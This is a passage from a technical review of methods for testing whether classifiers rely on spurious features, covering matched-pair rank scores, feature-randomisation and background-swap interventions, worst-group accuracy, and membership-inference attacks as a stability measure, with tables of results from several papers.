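Mahajan and colleagues measured ERM's ranks to see how well an ordinary classifier would find pairs, so they report them with the pair-learning network rather than with the other classifiers. Both sets of ranks use the last layer of a ResNet-18, and the sample sizes match. But they do not state whether the ERM network with a mean rank of 27.4 is the one with an accuracy of 93.0%, or how they decided when to stop training it. If they stopped ERM at its best top-10 overlap, as they did the pair-learning network, its rank would look better than that of an ERM model chosen for accuracy. This could account for part of the gap to MatchDG, but it seems less likely to explain the gap to Random-Match, which is four times as large.

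The ranks and the accuracies also come from different data. The ranks cover the training angles and apparently the training images, since Mahajan and colleagues attribute the lower ranks in the smaller clothing set to there being fewer alternative matches. The accuracies are for different images at 0 and 90 degrees. A model could therefore represent matched images similarly at the training angles and still misclassify images at angles outside that range.

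### Accuracy by share of true pairs

In a more controlled experiment in their matching paper, Mahajan and colleagues varied only the pairs. They trained classifiers on random same-class pairs after replacing a quarter, half or three quarters of them with true pairs.

| Share of true pairs | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Random-Match | 93.4% | 77.0% |
| 25% | 93.8% | 77.8% |
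| 50% | 94.0% | 78.0% |
| 75% | 94.7% | 78.9% |
| Perfect-Match | 96.0% | 81.6% |

Accuracy rises with each increase in the share of correct pairs, although the first two gains are no larger than about one standard deviation. The increase from 75% to 100% accounts for half of the total gain on digits and more than half on clothing, so even a minority of wrong pairs seems to lower accuracy noticeably.

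MatchDG is an exception to this pattern. Only 28.9% of its digit pairs were true, but its accuracy of 95.1% was higher than that of the classifier with 75% true pairs. On clothing, 17.9% of its pairs were true, and its accuracy of 80.9% was again higher than with 75% true pairs. The likely reason is that the images in its wrong pairs are more alike than those in random pairs. When MatchDG misses the true partner of a 4, it usually picks a 4 that its first network places nearby, and pulling two similar 4s together should do less damage than pulling together two very different ones. The random images that MatchDG adds to each batch may also have helped. In either case, the share of true pairs is an incomplete measure of how good a set of pairs is for training.

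Mahajan and colleagues did not publish ranks for the three intermediate classifiers. Those ranks would be a good test of the score, because the classifiers use the same form of penalty and differ only in how many of their pairs are true.

### When the pairs helped most

True pairs helped much more when the classifier had fewer training angles:

| Images | Training angles | ERM | Random-Match | MatchDG | Perfect-Match |
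|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| Digits | 30°, 45° | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Clothing | 30°, 45°, 60° | 36.1% | 38.4% | 43.8% | 54.0% |
| Clothing | 30°, 45° | 26.1% | 26.9% | 33.0% | 41.8% |

On digits, Perfect-Match beat ERM by 3 points with five training angles and by more than 20 with two. Dropping the outer angles also leaves the test angles further from the training angles, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the number of angles or the distance matters more.

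Other versions of the benchmark give smaller or reversed differences. Mahajan and colleagues also tested digits at six angles from 0 to 75 degrees, leaving out one angle at a time. They used 1,000 images per angle and LeNet, a much smaller network. The average accuracy was 94.1% for ERM, 97.1% for Random-Match, 97.4% for MatchDG and 97.8% for Perfect-Match, so random pairs brought most of the improvement. This version uses the same digits for training and testing, which makes the task easier.

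When the researchers instead used all 70,000 MNIST images and the set-up of DomainBed, a standard collection of tests for unseen domains, ERM reached 98.0%, ahead of MatchDG at 97.6% and Random-Match at 97.1%. They suspect that MatchDG needs a more powerful network to learn good pairs. Ordinary training on so many images may also leave little for matching to improve.

### The circularity of testing Perfect-Match with pairs

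Perfect-Match has the best mean rank and the highest accuracy on each dataset, but this is weak evidence that a low rank indicates stable features in models trained in other ways. The penalty Perfect-Match trains with and the mean rank both depend on the distance between true partners at the last layer, and both use the same angles and apparently the same images. Its mean rank of 1.84 on digits therefore mostly confirms that the training worked.

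The circularity is only partial, because a small distance between partners does not guarantee a good rank. On clothing, Perfect-Match put the true partner first only 9.2% of the time, about half as often as MatchDG's first network, which never saw the true pairs. Partial class collapse could explain this, but the paper does not report the distances that would show it. The matching penalty also does not directly optimise accuracy at 0 and 90 degrees. That accuracy shows that training on true pairs helps with new angles, but it does not show that the mean rank measures reliance.

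It would be fairer to test models that trained without any pairs. Mahajan and colleagues trained several on the digits, including IRM (92.8% accuracy) and CSD (94.5%), but in the matching paper they give ranks only for ERM. Another option is to score new digits in pairs that include an image at 0 or 90 degrees. Perfect-Match would then have to keep together pairs that include an angle it had not trained on. This would also expose a network that had only memorised how to undo the five training angles, which is the exception to Theorem 1.

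### Later use of the score

For their privacy paper, Mahajan and colleagues used 2,000 images per angle for both digits and clothing, and trained with two, three and five angles. They plotted ERM and the matching methods together, so the doubt about separate tables matters less there. Random-Match beat ERM on accuracy but had a worse mean rank, as already described, and this contrast therefore does not depend on how the first paper arranged its results. Perfect-Match had the lowest mean rank in every setting, but the circularity applies there too.

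A brief search found no study by other researchers that reuses, replicates or criticises the score on these images, though some may exist. Both papers are by the same three researchers and use the same network for the rotated images, so it is unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger or more recent models.

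## Experiments that change a known spurious feature

When we suspect that a model relies on a feature, we can change only that feature in the input and see whether the prediction changes. This experiment applies Su and Zhang's definition of use, but we first have to name the feature and find a way to change it without changing anything else, which is easiest in data built for the purpose.

### The slab dataset

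In their matching paper, Mahajan and colleagues adapted a small dataset that Shah and colleagues had designed to show that neural networks prefer simple features. Each example has one of two labels and two numerical features:

- The linear feature is spurious. It normally lies between 0.1 and 1 for class 1 and between −1 and −0.1 for class 0, so its sign gives the label. With probability p, which differs between domains, it falls between −0.1 and 0.1 instead and carries no information.
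- The slab feature is stable. Seven intervals, or slabs, cover the range from −1 to 1 and belong alternately to class 0 and class 1. In every domain, the slab indicates the wrong class 10% of the time.

A model needs one threshold to read the label from the linear feature but six to read it from the slabs.

The training domains had p = 0 and p = 0.1, with 1,000 examples each. The test domain had p = 1, which made the linear feature useless. Over ten runs, test accuracy averaged 57.6% for ERM, 59.5% for Random-Match and 77.8% for Perfect-Match. Three methods that match whole classes scored between 55.9% and 64.7%. Guessing gives 50% and the slabs alone allow at most 90%, so Perfect-Match achieved about 70% of the possible 40-point gain over guessing, and ERM about 19%.

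Mahajan and colleagues trained Perfect-Match on pairs of examples from the same slab, so its result shows that the penalty works when someone supplies the right pairs. Even with these pairs, the model was right 99.9% of the time in the first training domain, where the slabs alone allow only 90%, so it must also have used the linear feature or memorised individual examples.

### Randomising one feature

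Test accuracy at p = 1 depends mostly on how well a model has learned the slabs. To measure reliance on the linear feature more directly, Mahajan and colleagues used a randomised AUC in their privacy paper. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random example of class 1 than to a random example of class 0, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The randomised version works as follows:

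1. Take a set of labelled examples.
2. Replace each example's linear feature with a random draw from that feature's marginal distribution, meaning the values it takes across the whole set regardless of label. Shuffling the values among the examples does this.
3. Keep the slab feature and the label as they were.
4. Recompute the AUC.

A model that relies entirely on the linear feature drops to an AUC of about 0.5. A model that uses only the slabs keeps its AUC, which can be at most 0.90 because of the label noise.

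The score shows how well a model does without the linear feature, but not how much its performance dropped. Suppose a model ranks examples mainly by slab and uses the linear feature only to break ties. With p = 0, its AUC is 0.99 before randomisation and 0.90 afterwards. A model that uses only the slabs has an AUC of 0.90 both times, so it makes sense to report the AUC before and after randomisation.

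The choice of examples also matters. If p is 1, every linear value and every replacement lies in the uninformative middle band, so even a model that relies heavily on the linear feature would appear unaffected.

### Why a small shift hides reliance

The privacy paper kept the same training domains but tested at p = 0.2 and p = 0.9. It also included an oracle, a model trained with the linear feature held constant so that it could learn only from the slabs. At p = 0.9, only methods that relied on the stable feature were accurate. At p = 0.2, ERM was more accurate than the oracle, even though its low randomised AUC showed that it relied on the linear feature.

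The best achievable accuracies explain why:

| Features used | Formula | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slab only | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Linear only | 1 − p/2 | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Both, combined ideally | 1 − p/10 | 98% | 91% | 90% |

The linear feature alone predicts the label correctly whenever it lies outside the middle band, and half the time when it lies inside. At p = 0.2 it therefore has the same accuracy limit as the slabs, but it is much easier to learn. ERM needs to learn only a little about the slabs as well to overtake the oracle. So a model that relies more on a spurious feature can be more accurate on new data that resemble the training data.

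We calculated the last row of the table ourselves. The ideal combination uses the linear feature when it is informative and the slabs otherwise, and it is at least as accurate as the slabs alone in every domain. So a model could use the linear feature without doing badly at p = 1, and ERM did badly there because it had not learned the slabs properly. Randomising the linear feature would still reveal the ideal combination's reliance on it, because accuracy at p = 0.2 would fall from 98% to 58% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

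Whether relying on a spurious feature does any harm depends on how the feature relates to the label in the new domain. In the slab data, the linear feature only becomes uninformative. If its correlation with the label reversed, as colour's did in the third batch of Arjovsky and colleagues, the ideal combination would fail badly.

### Recoloured digits

The privacy paper contains a similar test on images. Mahajan and colleagues coloured 70% of the rotated digits, using colours that corresponded to the digit's class, and left the rest grey. They tested each model at unseen angles, first with the colours intact and then with every coloured test image changed to a different, randomly chosen colour.

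| Method | Accuracy, colours intact | Accuracy, recoloured | Drop in points | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2% | 25.3% | 69.9 | 97.7% |
| IRM | 95.4% | 25.4% | 70.0 | 97.9% |
| MatchDG | 95.5% | 25.5% | 70.0 | 95.3% |
| Random-Match | 96.8% | 28.9% | 67.9 | 83.0% |
| CSD | 96.6% | 42.9% | 53.7 | 92.4% |
| Perfect-Match | 95.7% | 93.4% | 2.3 | 69.9% |

With the colours intact, the methods were within 1.6 points of each other. After recolouring, Perfect-Match was more than 50 points ahead of the next best. (The text of the paper gives slightly different figures from its table, including 94.9% for Perfect-Match on recoloured digits, but the pattern is the same.)

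Although the paper does not discuss this, the size of the drop indicates how much each model relied on colour. A model that followed colour whenever it was present would get every coloured image right before recolouring and every one wrong afterwards, so it would lose exactly 70 points. ERM, IRM and MatchDG lost almost exactly that. They apparently ignored the shape of every coloured digit and used shape only for the grey ones, of which they got about 85% right. By the same reasoning, CSD still recognised roughly a quarter of the recoloured digits.

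MatchDG's result is disappointing because the method is meant to learn stable features without known pairs. Its first network may have paired green 4s with each other because of their colour, and training on such pairs would not teach the classifier to ignore colour.

At least some Perfect-Match pairs must have differed in colour. The table lists the method as "Perfect-Match/Hybrid", and Hybrid makes pairs by altering images. If those alterations included recolouring, the researchers had already targeted colour during training, and the test confirms that the model learned to ignore it.

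### Guessing an attribute from the predictions

The last column of the table comes from an attribute-inference attack, in which an attacker tries to learn a property of an input from the model's output. Here the attacker sees only the class probabilities and trains a small network to guess whether the image was coloured. The attack probably works because most models make more confident predictions on coloured digits than on grey ones.

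Mahajan and colleagues give 50% as the accuracy of random guessing. But if 70% of the attacker's test images are coloured, an attacker who always guesses "coloured" is right 70% of the time. Perfect-Match's 69.9% is therefore probably what an attacker would achieve with no useful information, so its result is better than the 50% baseline suggests.

Attack accuracy is a poor substitute for recolouring the digits. The attack detected colour less accurately with Random-Match than with CSD (83.0% against 92.4%), but Random-Match lost more accuracy when the colours changed. An attacker may also detect colour from a small difference in confidence that never changes the predicted digit.

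In another version, the attacker guessed the rotation angle from seven possibilities, so chance accuracy was 14.3%. On digits, the attacker was right 27.6% of the time for ERM, 25.0% for CSD, 19.3% for MatchDG and 16.6% for Perfect-Match. On chest X-rays, the attacker guessed which of three hospital datasets an image came from, with accuracies from 57.1% for Hybrid to 67.8% for CSD, compared with 33.3% by chance. The X-ray accuracies could be above chance even if the models used only signs of disease and not the hospital, because predicted probabilities of pneumonia would still differ if one hospital's patients were more severely ill.

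### Swapping backgrounds in photographs

In ordinary photographs, the background is the spurious feature that researchers change most often. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) reviews these tests. The best-known benchmark, ImageNet-9, cuts objects out of their photographs and pastes them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. Both sets involve pasting, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the background's content from the effect of pasting. CounterAnimal avoids pasting by using real photographs of animals on common and uncommon backgrounds, but then the animals differ as well as the backgrounds. Spawrious uses generated images.

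Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 classifiers. Li used half the classifiers to find the hardest way to pair each kind of object with a different kind of background, then tested the rest on new photographs. Their accuracy averaged 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one, so a pairing that is difficult for some classifiers tends to be difficult for others.

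Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea contributed most of the difference. The remaining labels still lowered accuracy by 3 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to meet Li's criterion. The background hardly mattered for dogs.

It is unclear how far these results reflect learned associations. Trucks rarely appear with the sea in the source photographs (2%), but buildings appear in 37% of the airplane photographs. A model may misclassify an airplane in front of a building because it has learned to associate airplanes with sky, or because the outline is harder to detect against windows and walls. The experiment shows that changing the background changes the prediction, but it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

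Pasting can itself affect a classifier's answer. Li checked for this by pasting objects back onto their own backgrounds and excluding any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Six of the 20 test classifiers failed this check on the new photographs, but including them barely changed the result.

If one classifier was reliably better than another across all combinations, it did not fall behind on the hardest pairing. Weaker classifiers also tended to lose more accuracy. So for these models, a demanding background test measures a real weakness but mostly preserves their ranking.

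Other kinds of classifier may behave differently. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines classifiers that use an image generator to reconstruct the image under each label, then choose the label with the least error. With the background removed, such a classifier was right 81.30% of the time, compared with 97.14% for a baseline. The reconstruction error covers the whole image, so a large background can outweigh the object.

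Background swapping can also be used in training, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that does this to reduce reliance on backgrounds. If a model was trained this way, a good score on a similar test mostly confirms that the training worked, much as a good mean rank does for Perfect-Match.

### Measuring an edit against a control

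Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, subtract the effect of a control from that of the edit. They studied models that answer questions about images. For example, they might erase a remote control from a photograph of a living room, leave the sofa and television in place, and ask whether the photograph contains a remote. As a control, they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. The correct answer is "no" both times, so

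reliance = error on the misleading question − error on the control question.

Subtracting the control removes much of the effect of a model's general tendency to answer "yes". It may not remove every side effect of the erasure, which could leave a blur where the remote had been. For two models, Mohammad and Younis therefore made placebo edits, which changed the answers by about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

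Reliance measured on edited images also predicted failures elsewhere. Nine models that were not used to design the score ranked in almost the same order by score as by how often real stickers with misleading words caused errors (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The score also helped predict which models would report objects that were absent from unedited photographs. These results suggest that the score measures more than how models respond to edited images.

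Their formula for a model's error in a new domain separates reliance from the conditions that make it harmful:

predicted error = error on the source questions + Σ R_j d_j.

Here R_j is the model's reliance on cue j, and d_j is the share of questions in the new domain for which that cue is misleading. Suppose model A has a source error of 5% and a reliance of 40 points, while model B has 10% and 10 points. If the cue misleads on 10% of questions, the predicted error is 9% for A and 11% for B, but if it misleads on half, the predicted error is 25% for A and 15% for B. Similarly, ERM does better than the oracle on the slab data at p = 0.2 and worse at p = 0.9.

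Mohammad and Younis tested predictions they had fixed in advance. Choosing models by this formula instead of by source error reduced the error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two collections of new images. Contrary to their prediction, it did not help on a third collection.

### Removing a cue inside the network

Changing the input is not the only possible intervention. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, run the same classifier on an image with a cue, such as a water background behind a bird, and on a copy without it. At one layer at a time, they replace the internal values at the cue's location with those from the copy. They then calculate the share of the cue's effect that this removes:

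W = (z − z_replaced)/(z − z_removed),

where z is the score of the originally predicted class, z_replaced is its score after the internal replacement and z_removed is its score for the copy without the cue. If removing the background lowers the score from 10 to 4 and the internal replacement lowers it to 9, W is 1/6.

The replacement removed much of the effect in early layers but little in later ones. For 86% to 93% of the images, depending on the dataset and network, it stopped working at some layer and remained ineffective for several more. The median point at which it stopped working was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then, information from the cue had spread to other locations. This spread may also help explain why Huang and Chang could replace the object patches in the last layers of their counting network without changing its answer.

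The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, refers to a cue's influence persisting after a local change deep in the network. Removing the cue from the image did affect the classifiers, because Wang and Lu kept only images for which doing so lowered the score of the predicted class by a set amount. To measure total reliance, it is therefore safer to change the input than to replace values at one internal location.

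Removing a cue from the input can also lower accuracy. In Waterbirds, a dataset where the background usually matches the kind of bird, removing the background cue raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 75.8% to 85.7%, but lowered it from 98.1% to 93.0% when the background matched the bird. The method also needs a mask showing where the cue is, so it cannot be used to discover unknown cues.

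### Searching for cues in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for cues in text classifiers. Their main task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. "Never" in the second sentence often goes with contradiction, for instance, but a classifier trained on such data may or may not rely on it. The procedure has five steps:

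1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. A further test checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second one checks the result.
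5. If the rewriting reliably lowers the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

Of ten patterns found in the data, the language model BERT met this procedure's criterion for using nine, and RoBERTa met it for six. Neither model met it for a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though that pattern raised the odds of its associated label tenfold. A strong association in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on a feature.

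The procedure tested 13 word patterns on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative, and confirmed none. This shows that the classifiers do not depend on these patterns once the sentiment is held fixed. They may still respond to words such as "brilliant". An edit has to preserve the review's sentiment, so it may replace "brilliant" with "superb", and a classifier that responds to both words will give the same answer.

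Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label. If 6% of edits change the correct label, those edits could lower the average probability by up to 6 points even if the classifier did not use the pattern at all. That is twice the 3-point threshold, so only effects well above the threshold are convincing. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that an edit often removes several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

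### What these tests add to pair scores, and what they miss

Changing a known spurious feature can show what a model relies on when pair scores cannot. It would distinguish the two models in the earlier brightness example, which differed only in their final layers. It can also expose reliance on a cue that stays with the object, such as a hospital's mark.

If the prediction does not change, however, we learn only about that feature and the changes we tried. We cannot tell from Perfect-Match's 93.4% on recoloured digits whether it relies on stroke thickness. Results for one cue also may not hold for another. Among the 18 models that Mohammad and Younis used to develop their score, those that relied more on the surrounding scene did not rely more on misleading text (correlation −0.34, confidence interval −0.76 to 0.20).

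Automated searches reduce this problem but do not remove it. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, Ravuru and Srivastava found patterns that covered six of eight known identity groups but missed "male" and "female". Their method can find only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes many aspects of topic and style.

Pair scores can reflect features that nobody has identified. If two scanners differ in contrast, sharpness and a third property that no one has noticed, all three can affect the distance between a patient's images. A poor score can therefore lead researchers to look for the cause, and they can then change the suspected feature to test whether it affects the predictions.

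Mahajan and colleagues report the randomised AUC only for the slab data and the mean rank only for the rotated images without colour, so they did not test whether the two approaches agree on the same models. The coloured digits would be a good place to compare the two approaches, because recolouring has already shown large differences between Perfect-Match, CSD and the other methods.

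## Tests that need no matched pairs

Most datasets contain no matched pairs, and researchers often can't create them by changing a suspected feature without damaging the rest of the input. They instead measure a model's accuracy in an unseen domain, its accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst, or how easily an attacker can tell which examples it trained on. These indirect tests use only the model's outputs, so they avoid the false alarm that pair scores give when a representation encodes a changing feature that the final layer ignores.

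### Accuracy in an unseen domain

As the slab data showed, accuracy in a new domain reveals reliance on a spurious feature only if the feature predicts the label much less well there. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so a model that follows colour looks worse than one that follows shape only if colour matches the label in fewer than 75% of the test images. Colour can therefore still match the label in most images when the test reveals reliance on it.

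*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a general version of this condition. The correlation between the non-causal feature and the label must either reverse in the new domain or become weak enough relative to the noise.

Many standard benchmarks don't seem to meet it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed and found that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the methods designed for unseen domains. Other researchers found that models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too, a pattern they call accuracy on the line. Both results could mean that spurious features rarely do harm in practice.

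Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the benchmarks instead. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of domain to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed accuracy on the line. They suggest looking for data in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has already broken the spurious relation.

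In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from the Stanford University AI institute HAI, Sanmi Koyejo describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Testing the model on X-rays from a second hospital would not reveal that it relies on the tube if most of those patients had also been treated. The failures would appear among untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

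In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues reported several real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. A later paper by Salaudeen and a different group argues that such reversals are common but that averages hide them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for them as follows:

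1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models, depending on the dataset, on the same training domains.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from those domains, and record which examples from the unseen domain it classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of the unseen examples, of a chosen size, on which the correlation between the two accuracies is as low as possible.
4. Recompute the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

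The table lists the largest subsets they found with a correlation below −0.3. We calculated the shares from their counts.

| Dataset | Examples in the unseen domain | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in four photo collections (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
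| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Photos, paintings and sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole unseen hospital system and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. On the wildlife images, the search selected infrared shots and shots of partly hidden bobcats, and left out daylight shots with the bobcat in the middle of the frame.

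The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets, so taking fewer images does not explain the reversals. It was weak in the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain them. But Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with reversals to make the correlation negative, and they tested them on separate models but with the same images. A difference in labelling could also produce the reversals. If the new hospital calls a borderline X-ray normal and the training hospitals do not, a model that uses only the lungs will make more errors there the better it has learned the training hospitals' convention.

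A more direct check compares accuracy in new domains with measured reliance in the same models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, make this comparison for models that find the answer to a question in a text. They measure reliance on five shortcuts, such as picking an answer near words from the question, by how far accuracy falls on data where the shortcut fails. They dispute the common assumption that accuracy on other datasets captures the failures a model will have in use.

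### Accuracy on the worst group

Averages hide failures on small groups, so many researchers report worst-group accuracy instead. They divide the test data into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious attribute, and take the lowest accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct predictions in g / examples in g).

The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, one for each combination of two kinds of bird and two kinds of background. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) trained an ordinary network on it that averaged 81.08% accuracy but reached only 34.41% on one of the two groups where bird and background don't match. A model that used only the background would misclassify every image in those two groups.

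The score requires a label for the spurious attribute on every test image, so someone has to name the feature first, as with an intervention. Unlike an intervention, it compares different images. A group can have low accuracy because its birds are harder to recognise, or because the training set contains few of them.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that worst-group benchmarks disagree about which training methods are best. In published results for 22 methods, the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Bell and colleagues explain the disagreement with a statistic K, which measures how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

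K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ERM model) ].

The reweighted model trains on the same data as the ERM model but gives small groups more weight, which makes the spurious feature less useful. K is high when the reweighted model fits the worst group much better than the ERM model does. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, where the reweighted model fit the worst group less well. Low worst-group accuracy on NICO++ therefore probably reflects general difficulty more than reliance on a spurious feature, and there is little reason to expect the two benchmarks to agree.

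Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a benchmark. ERM should do noticeably worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree best with others that have a similar K. ImageNetBG, which uses the original ImageNet-9 photographs, met none of them. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, failed the third.

They advise calculating K for one's own data and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In five of eight trials, this did at least as well as choosing by average score, but it never beat the better of two averages by more than 1.1 percentage points. Calculating K also requires group labels.

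If one classifier has good worst-group accuracy, another built on the same representation may not. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested this in *BiasFlow* using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men. A classifier trained with GroupDRO, which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When they froze its representation and trained a new final layer on the original, unbalanced data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% they got from an ERM representation. A probe could still predict gender 92.5% of the time.

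A penalty that brings the average representations of men and women within each class closer together raised the retrained classifier's worst-group accuracy to 64.1%. A pair score on the GroupDRO representation might have revealed the problem in advance, because that representation still encodes gender.

A method can also do well on these benchmarks without removing reliance. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, examined Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the final layer on balanced data and has had strong results on several benchmarks of spurious correlation. Their images join an MNIST digit, the spurious half, to a CIFAR-10 photograph, which determines the label. They replace one half at a time with the same half of another image and add up the changes in the model's outputs. The photograph's share of the total effect is

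change from replacing the photograph / (change from replacing the photograph + change from replacing the digit),

averaged over images. It was 69.9% for ERM and 81.6% after the final layer was retrained, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data where the digit did not predict the label. The digit therefore still influenced the outputs. Worst-group accuracy can miss such an influence, because it counts only predicted classes and the probabilities can change a good deal before the class does.

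### Finding the hard groups without labels

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) proposes a way to find the groups without labels for the spurious attribute. After ordinary training converges, Kumar blurs each training image heavily and flags it if the predicted class changes. A second network then trains with equal weight on flagged and unflagged images in each class. The table gives the results on Waterbirds, with accuracies on the test images.

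| Group | Training images | Flagged | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, balanced by flag | Accuracy, balanced by true group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, a gain about four fifths as large as the one from true group labels. The flags were quite inaccurate. They covered 70.4% of the images in the two small groups, and only 36.6% of the flagged images belonged to those groups. Kumar argues that this matters little, because giving extra weight to an ordinary image does less harm than overlooking a rare one.

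Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies most images by a shared rule and memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on the exceptions fragile. But blurring removes the details of the bird and leaves the colour of the background, so a simpler explanation may be that the network follows the background on blurred images. Its answer would then change mainly on images where the background doesn't match the bird. If so, the method will work for backgrounds but not for a small printed mark on an X-ray, which the blur would erase.

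The experiment used one dataset, one training run and one blur strength, and it didn't compare the method with others. Showing that worst-group accuracy had improved also required true group labels, so someone without them could use the flags but couldn't check whether they had helped.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use distances instead of blurring. They look for examples whose representation lies closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own. In their two-class model of the data, the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the examples and is B times as strong as the useful feature. Their condition for separating the rare examples from the common ones amounts to

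(2ρ − 1)B² > 1.

B must be above about 1.12 when ρ = 0.9 and above about 1.41 when ρ = 0.75. The method can therefore miss a spurious feature that the classifier relies on to some extent, if that feature is weaker than the useful one.

### Membership inference as a measure of stability

In their privacy paper, Mahajan and colleagues proposed a test that needs neither pairs nor attribute labels. It uses the model's loss on each example, which for a classifier is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. A model that uses only the causal features makes the same prediction for an object in every domain, and so has the same loss. If the new domain contains similar objects, the losses there should therefore resemble those on the training data. A model that relies on unstable features will tend to have higher losses in the new domain, and an attacker can use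 the difference to guess which examples were in the training set.

The attack works as follows:

1. Calculate the model's loss on a sample of training images and set a threshold at the average.
2. Take a fresh sample of training images and an equal number of images from the unseen domains.
3. Guess that an image was in the training set if its loss is below the threshold.
4. Report the share of correct guesses. If the losses have the same distribution in both samples, this is 50%.

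On the rotated digits and clothing images, attack accuracy ranked the methods in the same order as the mean rank did, whether training used two, three or five angles. Perfect-Match had the lowest attack accuracy in every case. Random-Match, which had beaten ERM and IRM on accuracy but not on mean rank, was also easier to attack than they were. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that attack accuracy measures stable features better than accuracy in unseen domains does, and that it could replace the mean rank when the matched pairs are unknown.

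They use two models, A and B, to explain how a model can have a smaller accuracy gap and still be easier to attack. We have added the numbers. Both models classify all their training images correctly, with a loss of 0.05 on 80% of them and 0.30 on the rest, so the threshold, which is the average training loss, is 0.10. With two classes, a prediction is correct if its loss is below log 2, or about 0.69.

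| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on unseen images | 0.05 for 70%, 2.0 for 30% | 0.5 for 90%, 2.0 for 10% |
| Accuracy on unseen images | 70% | 90% |
| Unseen images with a loss above 0.10 | 30% | 100% |
| Attack accuracy | (80% + 30%)/2 = 55% | (80% + 100%)/2 = 90% |

Model B loses 10 points of accuracy on new images, compared with 30 for model A, but B is far easier to attack because it is less confident on every new image than on any training image. Mahajan and colleagues compare B to Random-Match.

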